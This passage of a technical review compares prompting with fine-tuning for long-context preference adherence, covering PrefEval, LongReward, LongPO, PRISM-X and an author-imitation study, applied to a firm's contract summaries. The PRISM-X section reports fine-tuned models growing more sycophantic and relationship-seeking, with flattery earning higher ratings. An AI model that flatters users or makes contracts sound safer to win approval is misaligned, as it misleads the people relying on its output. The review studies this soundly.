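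In PrefEval, a user reveals a preference, and the conversation then moves to other subjects for up to 100,000 tokens. The user then asks a question to which the usual answer would violate the preference. For example, one user has a severe peanut allergy and later asks for authentic restaurants in Thailand. Another is afraid of birds and later asks for a good interactive pet for an apartment. The filler comes from real conversations between people and chatbots.

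The benchmark has 1,000 preferences with matching questions, on 20 topics such as travel, shopping and diet. Each preference comes in three forms, which makes 3,000 pairs. The user either states it in one sentence, reveals it by choosing one of several options, or mentions it in passing during a conversation about something else. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote about 10,000 candidate pairs, which people and models then filtered. They favoured questions that models tended to get wrong without knowing the preference, so the test is deliberately harder than ordinary requests.

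Claude 3 Sonnet also judged the answers. An answer had to both respect the preference and be helpful, so a refusal counted as a failure. The researchers checked 200 of the model's judgments by hand and found that 5% were wrong.

The table gives Claude 3 Sonnet's own adherence in percent, averaged over all topics, for preferences stated in one sentence.

| Help given to the model | 10 turns (3,000 tokens) | 70 turns (23,000 tokens) | 300 turns (100,000 tokens) |
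|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| One-sentence reminder to respect the user's preferences | 99.0 | 86.8 | 54.9 |
| The five most relevant earlier exchanges, found by a search | 92.2 | 77.7 | 69.8 |
| Request to criticise and revise its first answer | 93.3 | 63.1 | 21.6 |
| Five worked examples with reasoning | 79.2 | 34.1 | 25.6 |

The reminder doesn't repeat the preference, yet at 3,000 tokens it raised adherence from 13% to 99%. The model could evidently find the preference but usually didn't use it without the reminder. At 100,000 tokens the search did better than the reminder, which suggests that the model was also having trouble finding the preference. Guo and colleagues saw the same change in 2026 with the GPT-5 models, but only at 247,000 tokens.

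The paper's main finding is that unprompted adherence falls below 10% after ten turns in most models. This is true for preferences revealed by a choice, on which all six models in the main test scored between 6% and 8%, but the six averages for preferences stated outright ranged from 9.7% to 17.4%. The reminder raised five of the six models to between 85% and 99% after ten turns, but Llama 3 70B reached only 46%. In some of the remaining failures, the model named the right preference and then broke it, while in others it invented a preference the user didn't have.

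Zhao, Hong and colleagues tested four stronger models on a single topic, restaurants while travelling. Adherence is again in percent.

| Model | 3,000 tokens, no reminder | 3,000 tokens, reminder | 103,000 tokens, no reminder | 103,000 tokens, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 45 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 91 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 98 | 5 | 23 |
| o1-preview | 50 | 98 | 14 | 98 |

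With the reminder, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 91% to 5% as the conversation grew, while o1-preview stayed at 98%. o1-preview was an early reasoning model, and the researchers note that its extra computation may make the comparison unfair. Restaurants were also one of the harder topics. At 300 turns with the reminder, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 36% on restaurants and 55% across all topics. These models all date from 2024, so the results show what prompting could do then.

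In PrefEval, adding more preferences to a conversation made the models more likely to follow the first one, even when the new ones were unrelated to it. The added preferences may have reminded the models that the user had preferences. Eliav found that essays broke more rules as the list of rules grew, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because PrefEval scored only the first preference.

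### Training on short conversations, testing on longer ones

Zhao, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on answers it wrote itself. The model wrote them with the preference stated immediately before each question and the reminder added, the conditions in which it did best. The researchers then inserted 0, 5 or 10 turns of unrelated conversation between the preference and the question, and trained the model to produce the same answers. This resembles context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt the way it behaved with one.

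The model was fine-tuned on 80% of the topics and tested on the other 20%. Without any reminder, it followed preferences more often than the original model did with retrieval, previously the best method. Averaged over all topics, the original model with retrieval had followed preferences 91% of the time at 10 turns and 73% at 70 turns.

The new behaviour also carried over to longer inputs, which is called length generalization. A model trained with ten turns of filler (about 3,000 tokens) did much better at 70 turns (about 23,000 tokens) than models trained with less filler. Filler in the training data seems to matter because without it the model only practises using a preference that is right next to the question.

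All the training examples had openly stated preferences, but the model also improved on hidden ones. With five turns of filler, its adherence to preferences mentioned in passing rose from 2% to 55% for restaurants and from 15% to 74% for hotels. For preferences revealed by a choice, it rose from 4% to 14% for restaurants and from 11% to 52% for hotels.

Zhao, Hong and colleagues examined the model's attention to find out why its answers improved. In 100 unseen test examples, the trained model consistently attended more to the preference while writing its answer, by up to 4.97%. This fits the theory that training can change which parts of the input a head attends to, though it doesn't prove that the extra attention caused the better answers.

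The experiment used one small model and an LLM judge, and its inputs were no longer than 23,000 tokens, about half the length of the firm's contract. Every training example contained a preference relevant to the question, so the model might have learned to act as if there always is one. The experiment didn't test whether the model now applies preferences to questions they aren't relevant to.

The firm's problem is easier in that its house style is the same for every contract, so the model could learn the style itself rather than having to find it in the input. But the training examples would still need good summaries of long documents, which somebody has to produce or select.

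### Why people seldom rank answers about long documents

Reading takes up most of the time needed to collect preferences on long inputs. At 250 words a minute, a contract of 22,000 to 30,000 words takes one and a half to two hours to read. The reward model for InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts, and reading that many contracts would take about 50,000 hours, not counting the time to compare summaries.

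More annotation time wouldn't necessarily make labels reliable. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025) reports that on complex tasks, annotators struggled to write demanding questions and check answers exhaustively once the text exceeded 32,000 tokens. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people compared answers based on reviews, news, encyclopedia pages and research papers, and agreed only moderately on which was better (0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers attribute this partly to real differences in taste. A firm with a single house style would want to settle those differences before collecting data.

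Developers have therefore trained mostly on short examples. *LongPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that long examples made up about 0.1% of the data that taught the Llama 3.1 models to follow instructions. For *EngGPT2* (2026), developers built preference pairs totalling about a billion tokens. Most pairs were under 4,000 tokens, and the longest were up to 16,000. No person ranked the answers, because each pair had one from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B.

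People can still check a model's drafts. For the benchmark *LongBench Pro* (2026), models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read long documents and drafted questions, reference answers and explanations, which annotators then verified. That project produced a test and no training data, but the firm's editors could similarly correct draft summaries instead of writing them from scratch.

### Letting a stronger model write the answers

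For *LongAlign*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2024) had Claude 2.1 write both the tasks and the answers. They collected 10,000 texts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens from nine sources, including books, research papers and code. For each text, Claude wrote five questions of one type, such as summary or reasoning, and they picked one at random. They then used SFT to train ChatGLM3-6B, a small model whose context window they had extended to 64,000 tokens, on a mix of these examples and ordinary short conversations.

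The table shows the effect of the long examples. LongBench-Chat consists of 50 realistic requests about texts of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. GPT-4 graded all three tests.

| Long examples in the training data | LongBench-Chat (1–10) | Document summaries (0–100) | Short requests, MT-Bench (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.73 | 38.4 | 5.34 |
| 5,000 from LongAlign | 5.97 | 42.0 | 5.51 |
| 10,000 from LongAlign | 6.21 | 44.2 | 5.50 |
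| 12,000 from LongAlpaca | 4.46 | 44.1 | 4.93 |

The model needed long training examples as well as a longer context window. The first 5,000 examples brought most of the improvement on LongBench-Chat, and performance on short requests didn't suffer. LongAlpaca is an earlier dataset whose long examples come only from research papers and books. Training on it worked as well for summaries but much worse for realistic requests, and Bai and colleagues attribute the worse results to the dataset's lack of variety.

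How the training procedure weights examples also matters. To save time, the procedure joins several examples into packs of up to 64,000 tokens, and each pack counts equally towards the loss. A long document that fills a pack by itself therefore counts as much as a dozen short conversations that share one. Bai and colleagues corrected this so that every example counted equally, which reduced the weight of the longest examples. Scores on LongBench-Chat, which tests long requests, still rose from 5.76 to 6.21 for ChatGLM3 and from 5.89 to 6.10 for Llama 2 7B.

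SFT on such data also teaches the model any mistakes Claude 2.1 made, such as misreading a document or leaving something out. Automatic checks can catch some of the problems. *QwenLong-L1.5*, for instance, tested whether a model could answer questions without the document, to find those that didn't require reading it.

### Scoring long answers in parts

A judge model could rank the answers instead, but it would have to read the whole document too. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *LongReward*, divided the job into four scores from 0 to 10 and took their average:

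- **Helpfulness.** The judge reads only the request and the answer.
- **Logic.** It again reads only these two, and looks for contradictions and faulty reasoning.
- **Faithfulness.** The judge splits the answer into factual statements. A search finds the five passages of 128 tokens most relevant to each one, and the judge marks the statement as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0). The score is ten times the average.
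- **Completeness.** The judge goes through the document in chunks of 4,096 tokens and notes whatever bears on the request. It then compares the answer with the collected notes.

For each request, the model being trained wrote ten answers. GLM-4 scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the preferred and rejected outputs for DPO. Scoring each answer took tens of calls to GLM-4. For a 40,000-token contract, it would take about ten calls just to collect the notes for judging completeness.

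To test how well the scores match human preference, the researchers rated answers by hand and formed 464 pairs. LongReward picked the higher-rated answer in 66.2% of them. GLM-4 scored 57.1% when given the document and both answers at once, and a conventional reward model that never saw the document scored 58.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best method is noisy. Errors may be rarer in the training pairs, because the best and worst of ten answers should differ more than two arbitrary ones.

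Training on the noisy pairs still raised the average score on long tasks, from 55.0 to 59.9 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.6 to 62.1 for GLM-4-9B, with GPT-4o as the grader. Two authors also compared answers from Llama-3.1-8B before and after DPO, without knowing which was which. They preferred the answer from after DPO 54% of the time and the one from before 8% of the time, and called the rest ties.

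The new answers were also much more detailed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average number of facts per answer rose from 21.8 to 32.9, and the share that the document supported rose slightly, from 91.9% to 92.9%. Because the answers contained more facts, the average number of unsupported facts still rose, from about 1.8 to 2.3. That increase may matter more than the improved percentage to a reader who has to act on a contract summary. Adding material can also raise a completeness score, so a firm with a 300-word limit would need to score length as well.

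Pairing a strong model's answers with a weaker model's, much as in EngGPT2, needs no judge. Zhang, Hou and colleagues tried this with GLM-4's answers as the preferred ones. The two models they fine-tuned averaged 56.2 and 60.5, better than with SFT alone but worse than with LongReward.

### Using answers to short inputs as the preferred ones

Chen and colleagues removed the need for both a judge and a stronger model. Their method, LongPO, relies on the fact that models tend to answer better when they have less to read, as in the experiments by Du and colleagues. They built the training data as follows:

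1. Take a document of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens and pick a passage of up to 32,000 tokens at random.
2. Have the model write a question about the passage.
3. Have the model answer the question from the passage alone. This is the preferred output.
4. Have the same model answer the same question from the whole document. This is the rejected output.

Training then gives the model the whole document and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Nobody checks whether the preferred answer is better, so the pair has a false label if both answers are right or the passage misleads the model.

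The loss has the same shape as DPO's, with one change:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LongPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{h(y_w)}{h(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad h(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{long}})}{\pi_{\text{S}}(y \mid x_{\text{short}})}$$

Most symbols mean the same as in the DPO loss. The input $x_{\text{long}}$ contains the question and the whole document, while $x_{\text{short}}$ contains the question and only the passage. $\pi_{\text{S}}$ is the frozen starting model. In LongPO, the frozen model receives only the passage, so training keeps the model close to its good behaviour on short inputs. In ordinary DPO, the frozen model would also receive the whole document, and training would keep the model close to the starting model's poor behaviour on long inputs.

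Suppose the starting model assigns the preferred answer a probability 100 times higher with the passage than with the whole document, and the rejected answer a probability 100 times lower. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss for this pair starts at 1.26, whereas DPO's would start at 0.69. The loss falls to 0.69 once the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's, given the whole document, matches the frozen model's ratio given the passage. Further training raises the ratio beyond that. The full method adds an ordinary next-token loss on the long text and the preferred answers, and results were clearly worse without it.

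Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B in three ways on the same data. ∞Bench contains tasks on texts of more than 100,000 tokens. Its average here covers summaries and two kinds of questions about books.

| Mistral-7B | ∞Bench average | ∞Bench summaries | LongBench-Chat, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.8 | 22.1 | 4.10 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | 30.0 | 23.4 | 4.25 |
| DPO on the pairs | 25.6 | 15.2 | 4.08 |
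| LongPO on the pairs | 39.3 | 27.1 | 5.42 |

LongPO also preserved the model's abilities on short inputs. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 59.2 to 60.0, while SFT and DPO lowered scores on most short tests by 10 to 20 points. Giving the frozen model the short input seems to explain this, because adding the same constraint to SFT also preserved the short-input scores. But the comparison with plain SFT is somewhat unfair, since SFT used a learning rate 40 times as high, and larger updates to the weights tend to cause more forgetting.

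The improvement over the untrained Mistral is partly due to window size, because that model was built for 32,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B is a fairer test because it already had a window of 128,000. LongPO raised its average on ∞Bench, which tests how well a model uses long texts, from 27.1 to 40.5. It did not improve the model's score on LongBench-Chat, which tests how well a model follows realistic requests about such texts (5.80 before training and 5.75 after).

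A preference pair tells the model only which whole answer is better. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *OPSDL*, used the same idea of a short passage to give feedback on each token. The model writes an answer from the whole document. The same model then gets only the passage and the question, and computes how probable it finds every token of that answer. The feedback on a token is

$$A_t = \log \frac{P(y_t \mid \text{passage})}{P(y_t \mid \text{whole document})}$$

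where both probabilities also depend on the question and the answer so far. Suppose the answer gives a date that has a probability of 0.4 with the passage and 0.1 with the whole document. Then $A_t$ is 1.39, and training makes the date more probable. A date that the model picked up from an irrelevant clause would have a negative $A_t$ and become less probable. Tokens that are equally probable either way have no effect.

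Zhang, Ding and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5-7B, using 5,000 training examples. On RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding hidden facts, the model scored 25.1 on inputs of 128,000 tokens before this training. SFT raised this to 63.8, LongPO to 61.3 and OPSDL to 73.8. LongPO failed to converge on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, whereas OPSDL raised both models' scores by more than 30 points.

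The advantage on the small model may mostly be efficiency. Chen and colleagues' own LongPO version of the same model had reached 75.4 at that length with 32,000 examples. OPSDL also slightly reduced performance on short inputs, with MMLU falling from 74.3 to 73.1.

Both methods teach a model to do with a long document what it already does with a short one. They would suit a firm whose model follows the house style when summarizing two-page letters but not when summarizing contracts. If the model gets the style wrong on letters too, its answers on short inputs are no better as training examples than its answers on long ones. Summaries also need information from the whole contract, whereas each training question was written from a single passage.

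### Summaries and the data behind them

Earlier research on summaries shows that results depend heavily on what the training examples contain. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Readers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the references.

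Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) extended this to whole books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Their model summarised short sections, then summarised those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge each step without reading the book, which made human feedback practical. About 5% of the model's book summaries matched the quality of human-written ones.

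In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) found that people strongly preferred summaries from GPT-3, prompted with only a description of the task, to those from models fine-tuned on large collections of news summaries. The fine-tuned models had learned to imitate reference summaries that publishers had produced for other purposes. In one widely used collection, the "summary" is the article's opening sentence, which often contains facts that appear nowhere else in the text.

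Prompting won here, but that version of GPT-3 had itself been trained to follow instructions. The result is better described as a comparison of two sets of training data, in which the set closer to what readers want gave better results. The same could happen with the firm's archive. If lawyers wrote the old summaries in a hurry for their own files, SFT would teach the model to write hurried notes, and a good prompt might well do better. Summaries that editors have corrected for readers would be much better training material.

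Experiments on longer documents also show large effects from the choice of data. These are the summary scores from Zhang, Hou and colleagues, on documents averaging about 9,000 words or Chinese characters:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own instruction-tuned version | 35.3 | 47.9 |
| SFT on answers written by GLM-4 | 39.6 | 42.1 |
| The same, then DPO with GLM-4's answers preferred to the model's own | 40.3 | 47.8 |
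| The same, then DPO on pairs scored without the document | 42.7 | 48.2 |
| The same, then DPO on pairs scored by LongReward | 43.2 | 48.5 |

The same kind of SFT data produced a better summariser than the developer's version of Llama but a worse one than the developer's version of GLM-4. Whether fine-tuning helps therefore depends partly on how good the existing instruction-tuned model is, so the firm should compare its fine-tuned model with that one instead of a base model.

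The last two rows are surprisingly close. Most of the work in LongReward is checking summaries against the document, but this added only 0.5 and 0.3 points over a reward model that wasn't given the document. On questions about several documents, the same check added 6.2 points for Llama. Perhaps much of what GPT-4o rewarded in a summary, such as clarity or the amount of detail, could be judged without the source. A wrong deadline can't be spotted that way, so the firm shouldn't treat a good summary score as evidence of accuracy.

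Training on good data can also fail if the objective is wrong. Chen and colleagues trained three versions of Mistral-7B on the same examples, but the versions' summary scores ranged from 15.2 with DPO to 27.1 with LongPO, and DPO made the model worse at summarizing. Both studies scored the models automatically, and neither asked people to choose between summaries from a fine-tuned model and summaries from the same model with a carefully written prompt.

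## Which outputs people prefer when both methods are tried

The most direct way to compare prompting with fine-tuning is to show people outputs from both without saying which is which. Kirk and colleagues did this with chatbot conversations. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared each method's imitations of well-known authors with imitations by human writers. Fine-tuning did better in both experiments, but both also gave it more information about what people wanted.

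### PRISM-X: four models and 530 people

PRISM-X, the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, grew out of a 2023 dataset called PRISM. For PRISM, 1,500 people talked to a selection of 21 language models and gave about 68,000 ratings of the answers. They also described themselves and, in a few sentences, how they wanted an AI to behave. In September 2025, 530 of them, from 52 countries, came back to compare four models:

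- A generic model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, with no information about the participant.
- A pooled model, which was the same Llama after DPO on everybody's ratings together.
- A personal model, which also had DPO on these ratings but used a separate soft prompt of ten vectors for each participant.
- A prompted model, with a description of the participant in its system prompt.

Each participant got one of four versions of the prompted model at random. The model was a Llama with either 8 or 70 billion parameters. The description contained either demographic facts alone, such as age, gender and employment, or those facts plus the participant's own statement of preferences and a profile that GPT-4o wrote from their earlier conversations and ratings.

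The personal model had only about 45 ratings per person to learn from, which is very little for ten vectors of several thousand numbers each. Its design therefore shares most of the learning between people. Training produces ten soft prompts that are common to everyone, $V_1$ to $V_{10}$, and a set of ten weights for each person. The soft prompt for person $i$ is a blend of the common ones:

$$e_i = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_{ik} V_k$$

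Kirk and colleagues trained the soft prompts together with a LoRA adapter. For each pair of answers, the loss averages two DPO terms. One uses the participant's own soft prompt, and the other uses a generic soft prompt that can later serve people who have given no ratings.

Each participant talked to the models about four subjects: anything they liked, their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. The 2023 data covered only the first three. For each subject, the participant typed an opening message, saw one answer from every model in random order, and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked and rated the conversations, and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model.

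The last three columns of the table are relative to the generic model. If choices were random, each model would get 25% in the first column.

| Model | Favourite first answer (%) | Odds of ranking first after the conversation | Rating (0–100) | Weekly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8 | 1.7 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5 | 1.6 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7 | 0.8 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

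Kirk and colleagues estimate from the full rankings that the personal model would beat the prompted one in 65% of direct comparisons and the generic one in 59%, which are moderate differences. The advantage of fine-tuning was about as large for emotional wellbeing as for the three subjects in the training data. People's behavior was less clear-cut than their stated preferences. They wrote slightly more to the personal model, but no more to the pooled model than to the generic one.

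### Little gain from personal training

Most of the benefit came from learning what people in general like. The personal model's average rating was only 1.5 points above the pooled model's, and the difference in how often people ranked each one first could easily be due to chance.

Even the 1.5-point gap in ratings may be an overestimate. Technical errors interrupted 6.7% of conversations and were more common with the pooled model than with the others. The main analysis adjusts for the errors statistically. When Kirk and colleagues instead dropped every trial that contained an error, the gap shrank to 0.7 points.

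One suggested explanation for the personal model's small gain over the pooled model is that people's preferences overlap a good deal. Participants may instead have returned to the subjects they had discussed in 2023, so that the pooled model had already learned what suited them from the subject alone. The small number of ratings per person could also have limited the personal model. The firm has one house style for all its readers, so the pooled model is closer to its situation and the small personal gain doesn't matter much.

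### How much of the preference was for longer answers

All four models were told to answer in around 50 words. First answers averaged 262 characters (about 44 words) from the prompted model, 306 (about 51 words) from the generic model and 355 (about 59 words) from the two fine-tuned ones, assuming six characters a word, including the space. People therefore preferred the models that went over the requested length.

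Kirk and colleagues added length to their regressions to see how much it mattered. The first figure in each cell is the original estimate relative to the generic model, and the second is the estimate at equal length.

| Model | Odds of having the favourite first answer | Odds of ranking first | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 1.46 → 1.14 | 1.70 → 1.19 | +5.8 → +3.3 |
| Pooled | 1.31 → 1.02 | 1.60 → 1.19 | +4.3 → +2.5 |
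| Prompted | 0.80 → 0.98 | 0.80 → 1.00 | −3.6 → −2.0 |

At equal length, the prompted model did about as well as the generic one on both measures of first choice, though its ratings were still a little lower. The pooled model lost all of its advantage on first answers. The personal model kept a lead, which Kirk and colleagues take as a sign that personal training adds something besides length. The first-answer figures support this, but in the final rankings both fine-tuned models have the same adjusted odds.

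Adjusting for length may overcorrect, because if an answer's extra nine words contain a detail the person wanted, removing the effect of length also removes a real benefit. At least the length of a first answer can't result from the person liking the model, and the adjustment made the most difference to the pooled model on first answers.

### How good the prompts were

Kirk and colleagues say that they didn't optimise their prompts and that prompting probably works better on the strongest models. There are other reasons to think the prompts were weak. Half of them contained only demographic facts, not preferences. In the paper's example of a fuller prompt, the participant's statement is about the value of teamwork, which gives a model almost nothing to act on. None of the prompts included an answer the participant had liked, whereas fine-tuning used both liked and disliked answers.

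The choice of model also lowered the ratings for prompting. The prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama was rated 6 points lower than the prompted 8-billion-parameter one, which is surprising for a larger model. One possible reason is that the larger model gave shorter answers. The other three conditions used the smaller Llama, and when only that model is counted, the prompted version was rated about a point below the generic one. Describing the user in the prompt thus seems to have done little good or harm, and the larger model explains much of the apparent disadvantage of prompting. Which of the two descriptions the prompt contained made no clear difference.

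The age of the preferences in the prompts probably wasn't the problem. They were two years old, but 92% of participants agreed that their 2023 statement still represented their views. Participants also liked the idea of steering a model with written instructions. They rated the acceptability of personalisation based on stated preferences or ratings of answers at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from things like demographics, chat history or facial expressions.

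### Flattery and friendliness

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits to find out what else fine-tuning had changed. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (acting like a friend instead of a tool) by 0.63, and specificity by 0.46. It also made the models very slightly less willing to take a position.

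People gave higher ratings to conversations with more of the first three traits, even at equal length. Each additional point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by the changes that fine-tuning caused gives a rough idea of what lay behind its advantage:

| Change after fine-tuning | Associated gain in rating |
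|---|---|
| More specific answers | 2.2 |
| Longer conversations | 1.9 |
| More sycophancy | 1.1 |
| More relationship-seeking | 0.7 |

Together these come to about 6 of the 7 points by which the fine-tuned models outscored the other two. The calculation assumes that the traits caused the ratings, which the experiment can't show. If they did, flattery and friendliness account for about a quarter of the advantage, and more specific answers for about a third.

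In conversations with the fine-tuned models, sycophancy also built up, with more sycophantic answers tending to precede more sycophantic messages from the user, and vice versa. Kirk and colleagues warn that people reward these traits in a test lasting minutes, while the models' users may live with them for years. DPO can't account for this difference because it trains only on which answer people preferred at the time.

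Contract summaries give a model less opportunity to flatter, but a firm that trains on its readers' votes could have a similar problem, because clients may well prefer a summary that makes a contract sound safer than it is. The firm would be wise to have a lawyer check the preferred summaries before training on them.

### Simulated readers

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographics and written statements. In one version, GPT-4o held its own conversations with the four models and then ranked them. In another, it ranked transcripts of the real participant's conversations.

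GPT-4o was good at predicting which models people liked on average. With its own conversations it ranked all four models in the same order as people did, and with the real transcripts it only swapped the personal and pooled models. It was much worse at predicting individual preferences. It identified a participant's favourite 40% of the time from the real transcripts and 32% of the time from its own conversations, compared with 25% for guessing and 69% for the participant's own ratings.

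The order of presentation had an even larger effect when GPT-4o held the conversations itself. It ranked the first model best in 45% of trials and the last model best in 7%. The order was random, so the results were still right on average.

The simulated users also behaved unlike real ones. They tended to bring up familiar policy debates such as remote work, while real participants also raised abortion, immigration and recent news. They praised the assistant far more, scoring 3.4 for sycophancy compared with 1.2 for real users. The models in turn gave them more specific and much more opinionated answers. A test with simulated users therefore measures somewhat different model behaviour from what real users will see.

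GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues note that researchers have since developed better ways to simulate people. For the firm, the results suggest that an LLM judge could help choose between a prompt and a fine-tuned model if the summaries are shown in random order, but it would be a poor guide to what a particular client wants.

### Imitating fifty authors

An author's style is hard to put into words, so it is a good test of whether a model can learn a preference that nobody has fully stated. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Ernest Hemingway, and recruited 28 writers who together wrote three imitations of each author. Nearly all the writers came from leading American master's programmes in creative writing.

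The instructions for each imitation consisted of 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style by doctoral students of literature, and a detailed account of what happens in a real passage by the author. The task was to write that passage in up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions in their prompts.

For the fine-tuning condition, Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They prepared the data in three steps:

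1. Cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words.
2. Have GPT-4o describe the content of each passage in plain terms.
3. Use the description as the input and the author's passage as the output for SFT.

The model thus learned to turn a plain description into the author's prose. The researchers left the test passages out of the training data.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of texts, one by a human writer and one by a model, without knowing the source. For some pairs they chose the better-written text. For others they also saw the author's real passage and chose the text closer to its style. The writers never judged their own work. The two groups made 10,920 judgments in total.

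The paper reports odds ratios, which can make the differences look larger than they are. If the AI text wins with probability $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$ and the human text's odds are the inverse, so dividing one by the other gives

$$\text{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

An AI text that wins 74% of the time has odds of about 2.85, and squaring this gives an odds ratio of about 8. The table shows the reported odds ratios and the approximate share of judgments each corresponds to.

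| Readers and question | Prompted AI, odds ratio | Prompted AI chosen | Fine-tuned AI, odds ratio | Fine-tuned AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

The trained writers clearly preferred human texts to those from prompted models, but preferred texts from fine-tuned models to human ones. The general readers preferred the prompted texts to the human texts on quality, and fine-tuning only strengthened that preference. On style, they had no preference between prompted and human texts, but strongly preferred fine-tuned texts to human ones.

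### What fine-tuning changed in the writing

Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, flagged 97% of the prompted texts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. A second detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted texts and none of the fine-tuned ones.

The trained writers were less likely to choose a prompted text the more confidently Pangram identified it as AI. Fine-tuning largely removed this pattern. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that the density of clichés accounted for 16% of the link between detection and preference before fine-tuning and 1% afterwards, which is indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that instruction-tuned models have writing habits that 20 examples and a description of the style didn't suppress. Cho and colleagues reduced similar habits with a prompt that included the model's own failed attempts, but the prompts in the author experiment didn't include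 any.

The gain from fine-tuning was fairly consistent across the 30 authors. For each author, Chakrabarty and colleagues subtracted the share of judgments won by prompted models from the share won by the fine-tuned model. On style, the median gain was 34 percentage points, with a range of −12 to +67, and 29 authors had a positive gain. On quality, the median was 13 points, with a range of −14 to +46, and 24 authors had a positive gain.

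The amount of training text made no visible difference, although it ranged from two books for Tony Tulathimutte to 22 for Haruki Murakami. This is somewhat encouraging for a firm with a small archive. But two typical books of 50,000 to 80,000 words each contain as many words as 330 to 530 of the firm's summaries, so the experiment doesn't show that a few dozen summaries would be enough.

### Why the author experiment overstates the case for fine-tuning

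No reader compared a prompted text with a fine-tuned one. Readers compared each method's texts with those of human writers, so the results suggest which method they would prefer but don't settle it. The overall figures for prompting also average three models and 50 authors, while those for fine-tuning cover only GPT-4o and 30 authors. Comparing the gain for each author removes the difference in authors but not the difference in models.

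The results for individual authors depend on very few texts. Each fine-tuned model produced only one excerpt for the test, and readers judged that excerpt 72 times for style and 72 times for quality. One unusually good or bad excerpt could therefore account for a large gain or loss for an author.

Before anyone read the fine-tuned texts, GPT-4o corrected their grammar, awkward phrasing and logical inconsistencies. In rare cases, the researchers regenerated a text because it had copied the author's words or left out part of the content. Readers were therefore judging the fine-tuned model and the editing together, while the prompted texts apparently weren't edited.

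Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, calculate that fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as prompting on average. The prompts contained 20 excerpts, while training used whole books, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the method and how much from the extra text.

### What different readers look for

Chakrabarty and Dhillon describe a study with the same design, the same 50 authors and the same number of writers, so it seems to draw on the same experiment and shouldn't count as an independent replication. They report a smaller group of 131 general readers and decide each comparison by majority vote. The trained writers preferred the human text in 82.7% of comparisons with prompted models, but preferred the AI text in 62% of comparisons with fine-tuned ones. A majority vote of three people tends to exaggerate a preference, which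 may be why 82.7% is higher than the share of individual judgments that favored the human text.

The study also gives people's reasons for their preferences. General readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often said that one text was easier to follow. Trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery, syntax and the characters' inner lives. Many of the 21 writers interviewed after learning which texts were AI-generated said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

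The choice of judges can therefore affect which method seems worthwhile. When judging prompted texts, the trained writers agreed moderately well (0.58 for style and 0.41 for quality, where 0 is chance). General readers hardly agreed, at about 0.1 on both. The firm's editors are likely to notice departures from house style that its clients don't. If the clients mainly want a summary that is easy to follow, a prompted model may already satisfy them.

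### Whether the results carry over to contract summaries

The two experiments support fine-tuning for preferences that are easier to show than to describe, and the evidence from the author experiment is stronger. The differences in style in that experiment are large, and length can't easily explain them because the instructions set a target length for each text. In PRISM-X, much of fine-tuning's advantage disappears at equal length, and some of what remains may come from flattery.

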